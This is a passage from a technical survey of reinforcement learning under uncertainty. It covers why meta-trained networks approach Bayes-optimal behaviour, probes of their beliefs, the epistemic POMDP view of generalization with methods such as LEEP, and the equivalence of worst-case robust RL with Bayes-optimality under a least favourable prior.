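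*VariBAD* compares Bayes-optimal behaviour with Thompson sampling on a small grid, where an agent searches for a hidden goal and returns to its starting cell every 15 steps. The Bayes-optimal agent sweeps through the cells where the goal could still be. The Thompson sampler picks one possible cell, walks straight there, then picks another, and often crosses cells it has already ruled out. The Bayes-optimal agent does as well as an oracle policy from the second episode on, but Thompson sampling needs six episodes, a delay of 60 steps. The paper's network, meta-trained on this grid, matched the oracle from the third episode.

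### Why training should produce Bayes-optimal behaviour

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard explanation of why such a network ends up close to the Bayes-optimal agent, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into its policy.

Their argument starts from how the training data come about. For each trial, the designer draws a task $m$ from $b_0$ and lets the agent act in it with policy $\pi$, which produces a history $h$. The return $G(h)$ depends on the history, and the agent never sees $m$. Over $N$ trials, the average return estimates the average-case objective:

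$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} G\big(h^{(n)}\big) \;\approx\; \sum_m b_0(m)\, V^{\pi}_m .$$

By the reduction in the previous section, the policy that maximizes the right side is Bayes-optimal. A learner that fully maximizes the left side, with $N$ large, therefore behaves Bayes-optimally.

A network can learn to make Bayesian predictions by matching the frequencies in its training data. Suppose the tasks are coins with every bias equally likely, and the network learns to predict the next toss. Coins that favour heads produce more of the training sequences that begin with heads, heads, tails, and 3/5 of these sequences continue with heads. A Bayesian would predict heads with the same probability after two heads and one tail. The network only has to match this frequency because the sampling has already weighted each bias by how likely it is given the first three tosses. Ortega and colleagues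 call such data Bayes-filtered.

The usual training loss for prediction is the average of $-\log q(h)$, where $q(h)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the sequence $h$. This loss is lowest when $q(h) = \sum_m b_0(m) \Pr(h \mid m)$. Conditioning this mixture on the past gives the average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by the belief.

A recurrent network's output depends on the past only through its memory state, which starts every training trial at the same value. If two histories need different behaviour, now or later, they must produce different memory states. The memory state must therefore contain a sufficient statistic of the history, such as the numbers of heads and tails. The training objective doesn't require this statistic to be minimal, so the memory state may also contain unnecessary details.

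A reward-maximizing agent's memory is sufficient if it allows the agent to act optimally. When pulling S gives a reward of 0.95 and both environments start out equally likely, the optimal agent pulls S twice and its belief about which environment it is in never changes, so its memory can be empty. If a probe finds no belief in this agent, that does not show the agent is suboptimal.

The training signal also affects whether the agent becomes Bayes-optimal. In many simulators the designer can compute the oracle policy for each task and train the agent to imitate it. Ortega and colleagues show that this produces a Thompson sampler. The agent can't see which oracle it is imitating, so its best strategy is to choose each action with the probability it assigns to the oracle choosing that action. In the three-lever problem it would pull A or B with equal probability and earn 1.35. It would never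 learn to pull S, or the eleventh lever in the larger bandit, because an oracle already knows the task and never needs a safe option or more information. Training on reward gives the Bayes-optimal agent instead, but Ortega and colleagues consider this far harder, because there is no optimal policy available to imitate and the agent has to learn from data that depend on its own changing behaviour.

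### How strong the premises are

The argument holds only if the learner reaches the optimum, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". How hard this is depends partly on the tasks. There are about a million possible sequences of 20 coin tosses but only 21 possible numbers of heads, so a network that learns to ignore the order has far fewer cases to learn. Without such a symmetry, the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the trial. In the experiment by Duan and colleagues, the recurrent network fell short of the Gittins index on 50 levers, which shows that training can miss the optimum even when the network could represent it.

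The network must also have enough capacity to represent the optimal behaviour. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) studied transformers, some of which may lack this capacity. In their hardest prediction task, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair whose two parts follow separate random processes. The assignment of symbols to pairs changes with every sequence, so the network has to infer it each time. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian predictor loses 0.038 bits per symbol compared with a predictor that knows the source. Two-layer transformers lose 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, slightly more than the 0.124 lost by a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs, so there is no sign that they exploited the hidden structure. Eight-layer transformers trained on four times as much data lose 0.040 bits.

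*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports a similar trend in regression experiments, where the gap to the Bayesian predictor generally shrinks with more training sequences and longer contexts. Both results concern prediction, where every step supplies a correct answer to learn from. Learning Bayes-optimal behaviour from reward alone is probably harder than these results suggest.

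The remaining premise is that test tasks come from the training distribution. As the previous section explained, optimality on that distribution doesn't determine what an agent does after a history that never came up in training. Trials longer than those in training always produce such histories.

### The test by Mikulik and colleagues

Testing the argument requires tasks whose exact solution is known. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) used ten prediction tasks, such as predicting coin flips, dice rolls and normally distributed numbers, and four bandit tasks with two levers each. Every episode lasted 20 steps. They trained ten LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, on each task. The benchmark for the bandits was the Gittins index, which may not be exactly optimal for episodes this short.

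The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal solutions. The comparison used step-by-step probabilities for prediction tasks, but only the rewards earned for bandits, because several different bandit policies can be optimal. Training runs that differed at first converged to the same behaviour.

Matching behaviour doesn't show that the network computes anything like a belief, so Mikulik and colleagues borrowed a test from theoretical computer science. Treat both agents as machines that change state with every input and produce an output. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if there is a mapping $\phi$ from the states of $N$ to the states of $M$ such that

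- when both machines start from matching states and receive the same input, they end in matching states;
- in matching states, they give the same output for the same input.

The two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other. A neural network cannot be expected to achieve exact equality, so the researchers fed the same histories to both agents, trained a second network to serve as $\phi$, and measured two errors. State dissimilarity is the distance between the mapped states and the true ones. Output dissimilarity is how much the output changes when it is computed from the mapped state.

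The Bayes-optimal agent simulated the trained networks very well, but the networks did not always simulate the Bayes-optimal agent, probably because their memories are redundant. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same belief but may leave the network in two different states. If they do, a mapping from beliefs to network states will be wrong for at least one of these histories, because it assigns only one state to each belief. The redundancy does not harm behaviour as long as the network acts the same way in both states.

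Mikulik and colleagues report that even untrained networks often had low state dissimilarity on the bandits. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to map each history to a different internal state, from which a flexible enough $\phi$ can compute the belief. Low state dissimilarity is therefore poor evidence that training has produced a belief. The network's outputs are better evidence, since random weights are unlikely to produce good actions.

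The tasks are also very small, with two levers and 20 steps. Mikulik and colleagues conclude that agents become Bayes-optimal when the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. They warn that one or both conditions may not hold in more complex tasks.

### Looking for beliefs in other agents

Kuo and colleagues repeated the simulation test on harder problems, including bandits whose reward rates change, the 11-lever bandit and the Tiger problem. In the Tiger problem, the agent has to open one of two doors. Opening one gives a reward of 10, and opening the other, which hides a tiger, gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen for a noisy hint, which gives a reward of −1. They compared RL² with a network of the same size whose memory learns only to predict the next observation and reward, while a separate policy learns to act on that memory.

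On most of these tasks, both agents earned close to the Bayes-optimal return, but RL²'s memory matched the true beliefs less closely than the predictive agent's did. Near-optimal behaviour evidently doesn't require a compact belief. Returns differed on the hardest version of Tiger and on the 11-lever bandit, where only the predictive agent learned the optimal policy. RL² learned to explore correctly by pulling the eleventh lever first, but it didn't learn a memory that let it use the information consistently.

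Redundant memory may also hurt performance on new tasks, since a network that stores equivalent histories differently has to learn the right response to each one. Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on a Tiger problem in which the tiger moves and hints are right 70% of the time, then tested them with hints that were right 80% of the time. The predictive agent scored about −16, which is near-optimal, and RL² scored about −26. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because predictive training changes both what the network learns about the environment and how compactly the network stores it.

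A simpler kind of probe is meant to read the belief directly from a network's activations. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) shows that it has the same weakness as state dissimilarity. Abdullah X trained small transformers to predict sequences from a process with four hidden states, and all came close to the exact Bayesian predictor. When the observations were informative, a linear probe recovered the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.925. But a probe on an untrained transformer did about as well, and so did a probe given only the last four symbols.

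Intervening on the network is more informative than probing it. X replaced the activations at one position with the average activations for another hidden state. With informative observations, the output moved towards the predictions for that state, and inserting the average for a wrong state moved it away. With uninformative observations, this selectivity disappeared. The experiment used two-layer networks and five random seeds, so its numbers matter less than the need to always compare probe results with those from an untrained network.

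All of these tests depend on a known posterior, which nobody has for natural language. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues that earlier work therefore could not distinguish true Bayesian computation in language models from learned heuristics.

### Outside the training distribution

A network can do badly on unfamiliar tasks because it stops following Bayes' rule or because it follows the rule from a prior that doesn't fit. Feder and Urbanke separated these two causes by training transformers on 64 symbols that stand for pairs under a fixed code, then scrambling the code at test time. An exact Bayesian predictor with the training prior continues to model the data as two separate processes and never recovers. In one setting, its predicted long-run loss is 2.237 bits per symbol. On the test sequences, the exact Bayesian predictor lost 2.299 bits per symbol and the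 transformer lost 2.309. An exact Bayesian predictor with the same wrong prior would therefore make nearly all of the transformer's error. A broader training distribution could remove that error, but better optimization would not.

The scrambled sequences are very unlikely under the training prior but not impossible, so Bayes' rule still determines what to predict. Other studies find behaviour that is harder to reconcile with any belief. *Approximate Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (de Vries, 2026), a dissertation on meta-trained recurrent agents, estimates the belief implied by an agent's memory from how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its memory state. In a grid with a hidden goal, the implied belief of an agent trained only on reward grew steadily more confident, yet it changed by increasing amounts from step to step. A correct belief about a fixed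 task should stabilise. The estimate assumes that the memory state is at the peak of the belief, which may not be true, so some of the effect could come from the method. In a separate regression task, the networks' prediction error fell over the first 50 observations, the length of the training trials, and then rose slightly.

In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) infer a transformer's belief from its outputs alone. In the coin example, they show a trained transformer a few tosses, let it generate a long continuation from its own predictions, and record the share of heads. If the transformer is Bayesian, each continuation behaves like tosses of a single coin whose bias is drawn from its belief, so the distribution of shares over many continuations shows the whole belief. The prediction for the next toss is not enough to identify the belief. A model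 that is certain the coin is fair and a model that considers every bias equally likely both give heads a probability of 1/2, although only the second can learn more about the bias from further tosses.

Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to a transformer trained on eight regression tasks. On data from those tasks, the recovered belief matched the correct posterior over the eight. On data from new tasks, it matched neither that posterior nor the posterior for the wider distribution from which the eight were drawn. They don't know whether the transformer's belief really differs from both or whether their method fails on such data. In two other families of tasks, the belief stayed close to the posterior over the training tasks even on new data, though less clearly in one of them.

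As the number of training tasks grows, the recovered belief shifts from the posterior over those tasks towards the posterior for the wider distribution. Earlier studies had found the same shift in predictions. By the argument of Ortega and colleagues, this is a failure of optimization, because the network's training prior contains only the training tasks. The failure is useful because it lets the network handle tasks outside that set. With 32 regression tasks, the transformer first came close to the wider posterior, then moved back towards the posterior over the 32 tasks as training continued. As training brings an agent closer to Bayes-optimality for its training tasks, the agent increasingly treats every new task as one of them.

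## Generalizing from few training environments: the epistemic POMDP

An agent can fail on new tasks even when nothing about the task is hidden. For example, if a video-game agent sees the whole level on its screen, the problem is an ordinary MDP, and some memoryless policy is optimal in every level. But the agent trains on a limited number of levels and may misread a new one. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that limited training data turn a fully observed problem into a partially observed one at test time.

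They illustrate this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can follow a hand-drawn map that shows the right enclosure, or it can peek through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos, the robot learns to read every map correctly, so following the map is the best policy there. In new zoos it will misread some maps. If it misreads more than 5% of them, it would do better to peek, but nothing in training favored peeking.

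The same thing happens in the three-lever problem if we hang a picture above the levers that indicates the environment. The agent recognizes all its training pictures. In environment 1, A always gives a reward, so in training the agent gets a return of 2 whether it pulls A twice regardless of the outcome or plays A-first, which switches to B if A gives no reward. Now suppose a new picture leaves the agent only 80% sure that it is in environment 1. Pulling A twice has an expected return of 1.6, and A-first has an expected return of 1.76.

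### The construction

Let $D$ be everything the agent could learn from its training levels. Combining $D$ with a prior over environments gives a posterior $P(M \mid D)$. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP starts by drawing an environment $M$ from this posterior, and the agent plays the whole episode in $M$ without being told which environment it is. The epistemic POMDP is a latent MDP whose mixture weights are the posterior probabilities, except that there may be infinitely many environments.

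The expected return of a policy $\pi$ in this POMDP is

$$\sum_M P(M \mid D)\, V^{\pi}_M = \mathbb{E}\left[ V^{\pi}_M \mid D \right].$$

If the true environment is drawn from the same prior, the right side is the expected return of $\pi$ at test time. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore also the best for generalization, given the training data.

Each $M$ is a complete environment, not a single level. It specifies what every action does in every possible level, including levels the agent has never seen. The plausible environments all match on the training levels but may differ on the rest.

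In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent faces a new hidden task in every trial, so it starts each trial uncertain no matter how long it has trained. The epistemic POMDP has one true environment, and the agent is uncertain only because it lacks data, so enough training levels would remove the uncertainty. The agent also has just one test episode, so exploring is worthwhile only if it increases the return within that episode.

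A meta-learner faces hidden tasks during training and can learn to infer them, whereas an agent trained on visible levels faces no such uncertainty until the test. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the epistemic POMDP is only an interpretation of the agent's uncertainty, and that the agent never acts in it.

### Guessing the label of an image

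To test the idea, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a reinforcement learning problem. The agent sees a picture from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing items with ten labels, and guesses the label. A correct guess ends the episode with no penalty. A wrong guess brings a penalty of 1, and the agent guesses again for the same picture, up to 20 times in total.

An agent was trained on 10,000 images with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. Its policy was deterministic and memoryless, so when its first guess at an image's label was wrong, it repeated that guess until time ran out. Two variants did better on new images. One guessed at random after a wrong first guess, and the other tried the labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training images.

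Suppose a new image leaves two possible labels, with probabilities 0.64 and 0.36. Without a limit on guesses, the options compare as follows:

| Rule | Expected number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Try the likelier label, then the other | 0.36 |
| Guess in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities | 0.96 |
| Guess in proportion to the probabilities | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin each time | 1 |
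| Always guess the likelier label | Infinite |

Elimination is the best policy overall. It makes one wrong guess in 36% of cases and none in the others. A policy that always guesses the more likely label would never finish in those 36% of cases. With the limit of 20 guesses, it would average 7.2 wrong guesses.

The square-root rule is the best a memoryless policy can do. Let $p_y$ be the probability that label $y$ is correct and $q_y$ the probability that the agent guesses it. If $y$ is correct, the agent needs $1/q_y$ guesses on average, and all but the last are wrong. The expected number of wrong guesses is therefore

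$$\sum_y p_y \left( \frac{1}{q_y} - 1 \right) = \sum_y \frac{p_y}{q_y} - 1 .$$

At the minimum, shifting a tiny amount of probability from one label to another must not change the sum. This requires $p_y / q_y^2$ to be the same for every label, so $q_y$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$. Substituting this gives a minimum of $\left( \sum_y \sqrt{p_y} \right)^2 - 1$. In the example, the square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so the agent guesses the two labels with probabilities 4/7 and 3/7, and makes $1.4^2 - 1 = 0.96$ wrong guesses on average. It guesses the less likely label more often than that label is correct, because a label it rarely guesses takes a long time to come up.

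If the episode ended after a single guess, the agent would maximize $\sum_y p_y q_y$ by always choosing the most likely label, as in ordinary classification. The problem changes only because the agent can act again after a mistake, which is why Ghosh and colleagues consider generalization harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning.

### Why simpler fixes can fail

A policy that is optimal in almost every plausible environment can still do badly on average. Ghosh and colleagues show this with two environments and two actions. Staying gives a reward of 0 in both environments. Switching gives a reward of 1 in the first and $-c$ in the second. If the second environment has a probability of 0.01 and $c$ is 199, always switching is optimal with a probability of 99%, but its expected reward is −1 per step. Choosing at random has an expected reward of −0.5 per step, and always staying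 has 0. An agent that sees and remembers its rewards can do better than any of these by switching once and continuing to switch only if the first reward was positive. Its expected reward is −1 on the first step and 0.99 on each later step.

The best policy may also choose actions that are suboptimal in every plausible environment. With one pull left in the three-lever problem and both environments equally likely, the agent should pull S, even though A is better in environment 1 and B is better in environment 2. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best memoryless policy may share no action with the optimal policy of any plausible environment. Policies with memory may also need actions that are suboptimal in every environment, as the informative lever in the previous section's 11-lever bandit shows. So one can't always build the best policy by combining the environments' optimal policies.

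Random guessing beats repeating the same guess, and a common way to make an agent more random everywhere is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over several actions. This bonus can produce exactly the right policy for the guessing game. If an agent maximizes reward plus entropy in a one-step problem where label $y$ gives reward $r_y$, it chooses $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_y}$. This is the square-root rule if $r_y$ happens to be half the logarithm of $p_y$.

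The same bonus is harmful in other problems. Ghosh and colleagues describe a branching maze where the goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right end. The agent returns to the start whenever it reaches a wrong end. A deterministic memoryless policy always takes the same route, so it never finds the goal in at least one of the two environments. The best memoryless policy chooses at random at the first fork, where it doesn't know which way to go, and then keeps going the same way, reaching the goal on half its trips. If there are 20 forks and the agent also turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each later fork, it reaches the goal on only 7% of its trips. An agent that turns at random at every fork gets there about once in a million trips.

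### LEEP

The epistemic POMDP suggests training on several environments drawn from the posterior. LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), the algorithm that Ghosh and colleagues propose, approximates these draws by resampling the training levels:

1. Draw four sets of levels from the training levels, with replacement, so that each set repeats some levels and omits others.
2. Train one policy on each set with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.
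3. Combine the four into a linked policy, which gives each action the highest probability that any of them gives it and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
4. During training, penalize each policy for differing from the linked policy. At test time, use the linked policy.

The policy $\pi_i$ for the $i$-th set $M_i$ maximizes

$$V^{\pi_i}_{M_i} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{link}}(\cdot \mid s)\big) \right],$$

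where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty.

The penalty comes from a lower bound. If each $\pi_i$ earns a high return in its own environment and a single policy closely imitates all of them, then that policy must earn a high average return across the environments. Ghosh and colleagues prove that jointly optimizing a version of this objective over all the policies yields the best policy for the POMDP made up of the sampled environments. The proof requires $\alpha$ to be at least $\sqrt{2}\, r_{\max} / ((1-\gamma)^2 n)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $n$ is the number of policies. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $r_{\max} = 1$ and four policies, $\alpha$ would have to exceed 3,500. The experiments use $\alpha = 1$ and a slightly different penalty, so the proof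 motivates LEEP but doesn't cover the algorithm they ran.

The rule for combining policies is also a design choice. Ghosh and colleagues chose the maximum to avoid dismissing an action that only one policy favours. If three policies always go left and one always goes right, the linked policy gives each direction a probability of 1/2, whereas averaging would give 3/4 and 1/4. In a guessing game with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, both rules would lead to one wrong guess on average, compared with 0.87 for the square-root rule.

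Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. They chose games where earlier work had found a large gap between training and test returns. The agent sees an image of the game and has 15 actions. It trains on 200 levels and is then tested on levels from the full distribution. LEEP had a higher test return than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish its return was similar but varied less between runs. LEEP's four policies together used as much experience as the single PPO agent.

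One of the lead authors gives the test returns after 25 million steps in a dissertation (Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*):

| Game | PPO | PPO with recurrent encoder | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.11 | 5.25 | 6.53 |
| Heist | 2.84 | 2.83 | 3.73 |
| BigFish | 3.89 | 2.74 | 4.16 |
| Dodgeball | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.69 |

At this point in training, LEEP has a clear advantage in Maze and Heist. Its advantage in BigFish is small compared with the variation between PPO runs, and it has no advantage in Dodgeball.

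The middle column shows that memory alone doesn't help. Rahme gave PPO a recurrent encoder that learned to identify the current level from the agent's experience. The encoder identified training levels with more than 99% accuracy, but the agent did no better on new levels. During training the agent can see which level it is in, so it never has to learn to handle uncertainty.

With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test return fell during training until it was worse than the random policy's return at the start. A random agent can do better because it sometimes finds the exit by chance, while an agent that confidently repeats a wrong turn stays stuck. LEEP avoided this decline.

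The penalty and the maximum both contributed to LEEP's performance in Maze. Removing the penalty, or replacing the maximum with an average, left an ensemble that did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Distral, a similar method for learning several tasks at once, sped up training but did not improve generalization as LEEP did. The return in Maze also rose with the number of policies, from 5.11 with one to 5.85 with two, 6.53 with four and 6.91 with eight, although the larger ensembles had more training in total.

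### From hedging to adapting

LEEP's final policy is memoryless, so it can hedge by acting randomly but can't rule out an action that has just failed. The 2022 paper by Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues adds this ability with an algorithm called APE-V. It is designed for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from recorded data and can't collect more before the test. APE-V trains several value functions, which predict the return from each action, and a policy that takes a weight for each of them as an extra input. The weights are equal at the start of the test. When a value function's predictions don't match what happens, its weight falls and the policy adjusts its behaviour.

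In one test the agent has to leave a room with four doors, and an image indicates which door is unlocked. A memoryless agent that misclassifies the image tries the same locked door forever. APE-V tries another door, and Ghosh and colleagues found that it often got out even when only one of its value functions had classified the image correctly. After training on 200 Procgen mazes, APE-V solved 31% of new ones, while an agent without an ensemble solved 24%. After training on 1,000, they solved 79% and 75%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

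*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tests the same idea on a larger scale. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment on the recorded data. For each imagined episode, it picks one model at random and uses it until the episode ends. A recurrent agent learns from these episodes, so it is training on an epistemic POMDP with 100 equally likely environments. An imagined episode stops early if the agent reaches a situation where the models' predictions differ more than they ever do on the recorded data.

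NEUBAY set a new best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and 3 of these gains were statistically significant. On the most widely used group of tasks, in which simulated robots learn to run or hop, it scored 80.1 on average, below the best competing method's 83.6. It tended to do well when the recorded behaviour was poor, because there was more to gain from trying something else. It was among the best methods on only 3 of the 15 datasets where the recorded behaviour was better but covered few situations. Ni and colleagues tuned NEUBAY's settings in the real environment, as is usual on these benchmarks, so the scores are probably higher than a user without that access would get.

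They also compared NEUBAY with a version that saw only the current state. This version scored lower on the running and hopping tasks (75.8 versus 80.1) but slightly higher on a second benchmark with the same robots (66.8 versus 64.7). On the four mazes where a simulated ant had any success, it scored 1.3, versus 43.2 for NEUBAY. So adapting within an episode can be essential, but many standard tasks hardly require it.

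### Rival explanations and other routes

Recent work still accepts the 2021 view that generalization problems are inherently partially observable. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) credits Ghosh and colleagues with demonstrating this. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) notes that a purely reactive policy can't anticipate how an unfamiliar level will behave, so it combines such a policy with a small language model that plans. To measure uncertainty, the method runs the policy network several times with some units switched off at random and checks how much the action probabilities vary.

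The explanation for LEEP's success is less certain, because similar methods work without relying on a posterior. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) train one agent, then train several networks to imitate it, all on the same data. They average the networks' outputs to get the final policy. In a task where a robot arm has to reach a target from new angles, the test return rose from 0.78 with one network to 0.86 with 10 and 0.98 with 100, while the training return stayed at 1.17.

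Weltevrede and colleagues attribute the gain to symmetry. The right movement doesn't depend on the angle from which the arm approaches the target, and the output of a large ensemble trained on some angles comes closer to being independent of the angle. Their bound on the loss in test return has one term that shrinks as the number of networks grows and another that shrinks as the training data cover more of the possible angles. *Representation Convergence* (2025) is closer to LEEP in structure, since it trains two agents on Procgen and has them learn from each other. It attributes the improvement to regularization, which makes the agents less likely to rely on accidental features of their training levels.

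These accounts concern how to make a network interpret new levels correctly. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same goal, and gives the agent a more compact description of its situation for when the test problem is larger than the training problems. The epistemic POMDP concerns what the agent should do when it still misinterprets a level. The two approaches are compatible, but one can't tell from a higher test score which of them produced it.

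### Can anyone compute the posterior?

Test return equals return in the epistemic POMDP only if the prior is right, and nobody can write down a prior over all the games that might look like Maze. Ghosh and colleagues call LEEP a crude approximation that uses few posterior samples. In the APE-V paper, they say that an accurate posterior over environments is unobtainable in most applications, so APE-V uses value functions instead.

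A more specific weakness of resampling the levels is that it doesn't represent uncertainty about new ones. The environments in a true posterior work the same way on the training levels but differently on new levels. LEEP's four samples contain only training levels, and an action has the same effect in a given level whichever sample the level appears in. The agent can also see which level it is in, so a policy that is optimal in every training level is optimal in all four samples. Solving LEEP's POMDP exactly would therefore yield the policy that ordinary training already looks for.

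LEEP can still help because its networks don't solve the problem exactly. Each sample leaves out about 73 of the 200 levels on average. When one policy plays a level that another wasn't trained on, the second policy's actions show how a trained network behaves on a new level. The penalty then discourages the first policy from taking actions that a network takes only after training on that level. This is closer to cross-validation, which tests a model on data held out of its training, than to Bayesian inference. It also fits the regularization account at least as well as the Bayesian one. The published comparisons vary the penalty, the combining rule and the number of policies, but not the resampling, so it is unclear how much the resampling contributes.

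NEUBAY is closer to the original construction. Its models make different predictions about actions missing from the data, so the agent encounters real disagreement during training and can learn to resolve it. Approximating with fewer models lowered the score on the running and hopping tasks, from 80.1 with 100 models to 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with 5. But even 100 models don't amount to a carefully chosen prior, because their predictions outside the data depend on the networks' design and random starting weights.

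An agent that can remember its failures depends much less on an accurate posterior than one that has to hedge by acting randomly. Suppose the agent in the guessing game is overconfident and assigns the two labels probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 when the true ones are 0.64 and 0.36. Elimination still makes 0.36 wrong guesses on average, because it uses only which label is more likely. The square-root rule makes 3.65, almost four times as many as with the right probabilities.

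Most offline methods do not use the posterior. They are conservative: they penalize actions with little data, which often amounts to maximizing the worst-case return over the environments consistent with the data. Ni and colleagues compare conservative and Bayesian agents on a two-lever bandit where the data cover only one lever, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A sufficiently conservative agent pulls that lever forever. The Bayesian agent tries the other lever for a while, losing a little if it is worse and gaining much more if it is much better.

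## Worst-case robustness as a POMDP with an adversarial prior

Robust reinforcement learning judges a policy by its return in the worst environment in an uncertainty set, the set of models on which the policy must perform well. Here the set is a finite list of environments, numbered 1 to $n$. An adversary picks one before the episode and can't change it afterwards, so the uncertainty is static. The agent knows the list but not the choice. The designer wants the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the worst-case return, $\min_{m} V^{\pi}_m$.

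A list of possible environments differs from a latent MDP only in having no prior over them. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that such a list is not a POMDP, because a POMDP includes a distribution over initial states. The list becomes a POMDP if the adversary supplies that distribution.

### From a worst environment to a worst prior

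For a fixed policy, an average of its returns is never below the smallest of them, and a prior that puts all its weight on the worst environment gives exactly the smallest. So

$$\min_{m} V^{\pi}_m = \min_{b} \sum_m b(m)\, V^{\pi}_m ,$$

where $b$ ranges over all priors on the list. An adversary who already knows the policy therefore does equally well with a single environment or a prior. The robust problem is then a POMDP with state $(m, s)$ in which the adversary picks the initial belief about $m$.

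In this formula the designer commits to a policy and the adversary responds. Now reverse the order. If the adversary has to announce its prior $b$ before the designer chooses, the agent can play the Bayes-optimal policy for $b$ and earn $V^*(b)$. The adversary's best announcement is the prior at which $V^*$ is lowest, called the least favourable prior. The central result is that the order makes no difference:

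$$\max_{\pi} \min_{m} V^{\pi}_m = \min_{b} V^*(b).$$

The best worst-case return equals the Bayes-optimal return under the least favourable prior.

### Proving the identity

The easy direction is that the left side can't exceed the right. If a policy earns at least $g$ in every environment, it earns at least $g$ on average under every prior, so $V^*(b) \ge g$ for every $b$.

The other direction needs the minimax theorem from game theory. With a finite horizon and finitely many actions and observations, there are only finitely many deterministic history-dependent policies $d$. A mixed policy plays each with some probability $y(d)$, and by Kuhn's theorem every stochastic history-dependent policy has an equivalent mixed one. If the adversary uses the prior $b$, the expected return is

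$$U(y, b) = \sum_{d} \sum_{m} y(d)\, b(m)\, V^{d}_m .$$

This is the payoff of a game played on a table. The agent picks a row $d$, the adversary picks a column $m$, and the entry $V^d_m$ is what the agent wins and the adversary loses. For any finite table, von Neumann's minimax theorem states that if both players may randomize, neither gains from moving last:

$$\max_{y} \min_{b} U(y,b) = \min_{b} \max_{y} U(y,b).$$

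The left side is the best worst-case return. On the right, for fixed $b$, $U$ is an average over the rows, so some single row does at least as well as any mixture. The inner maximum is therefore $V^*(b)$, which completes the proof.

In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) prove the identity this way for a finite list of MDPs. Bovy and colleagues (2026) do so for a finite list of POMDPs, and add that the agent never has to mix more than $n$ deterministic policies, however many are available.

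### The three-lever problem in the worst case

Let $p$ be the prior probability of environment 1. A-first returns 2 in environment 1 and 0.8 in environment 2, and B-first returns 1 and 1.6. Pulling S twice returns 1.2 in both. The optimal value is

$$V^*(p) = \max(0.8 + 1.2p,\; 1.6 - 0.6p).$$

S twice doesn't appear because one of the other two policies beats it at every prior. The two lines cross at $p = 4/9$, at a height of 4/3. This is the lowest point of $V^*$, so $4/9$ is the least favourable prior and no policy can guarantee more than 4/3.

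The agent can reach 4/3 by randomizing between A-first and B-first. If it plays A-first with probability $q$, its expected return is $1 + q$ in environment 1 and $1.6 - 0.8q$ in environment 2. Both equal 4/3 at $q = 1/3$. The agent could roll a die, start with A on a one or a two and with B otherwise, and then use its first reward to choose the second lever.

The picture shows why mixing works. A-first's line rises with slope 1.2 and B-first's falls with slope 0.6, so weighting them by 1/3 and 2/3 gives a flat line, which touches the V at its lowest point. The mixed policy therefore has the same return in both environments, and the adversary gains nothing by favouring either. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014) calls such a policy equalising. With more than two environments, the returns have to be equal only in those to which the least favourable prior gives positive probability,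 and may be higher in the rest.

Every robust policy is Bayes-optimal for the least favourable prior, but planning for that prior can also produce a policy that isn't robust. At $p = 4/9$, A-first and B-first are both Bayes-optimal, but their worst-case returns are 0.8 and 1. An ordinary POMDP solver given this prior would probably return one of these two policies. Pulling S twice guarantees 1.2, more than either, although it isn't Bayes-optimal for any prior. Kleine Buening and colleagues likewise note that a deterministic best response to a prior does not in general solve the worst-case problem.

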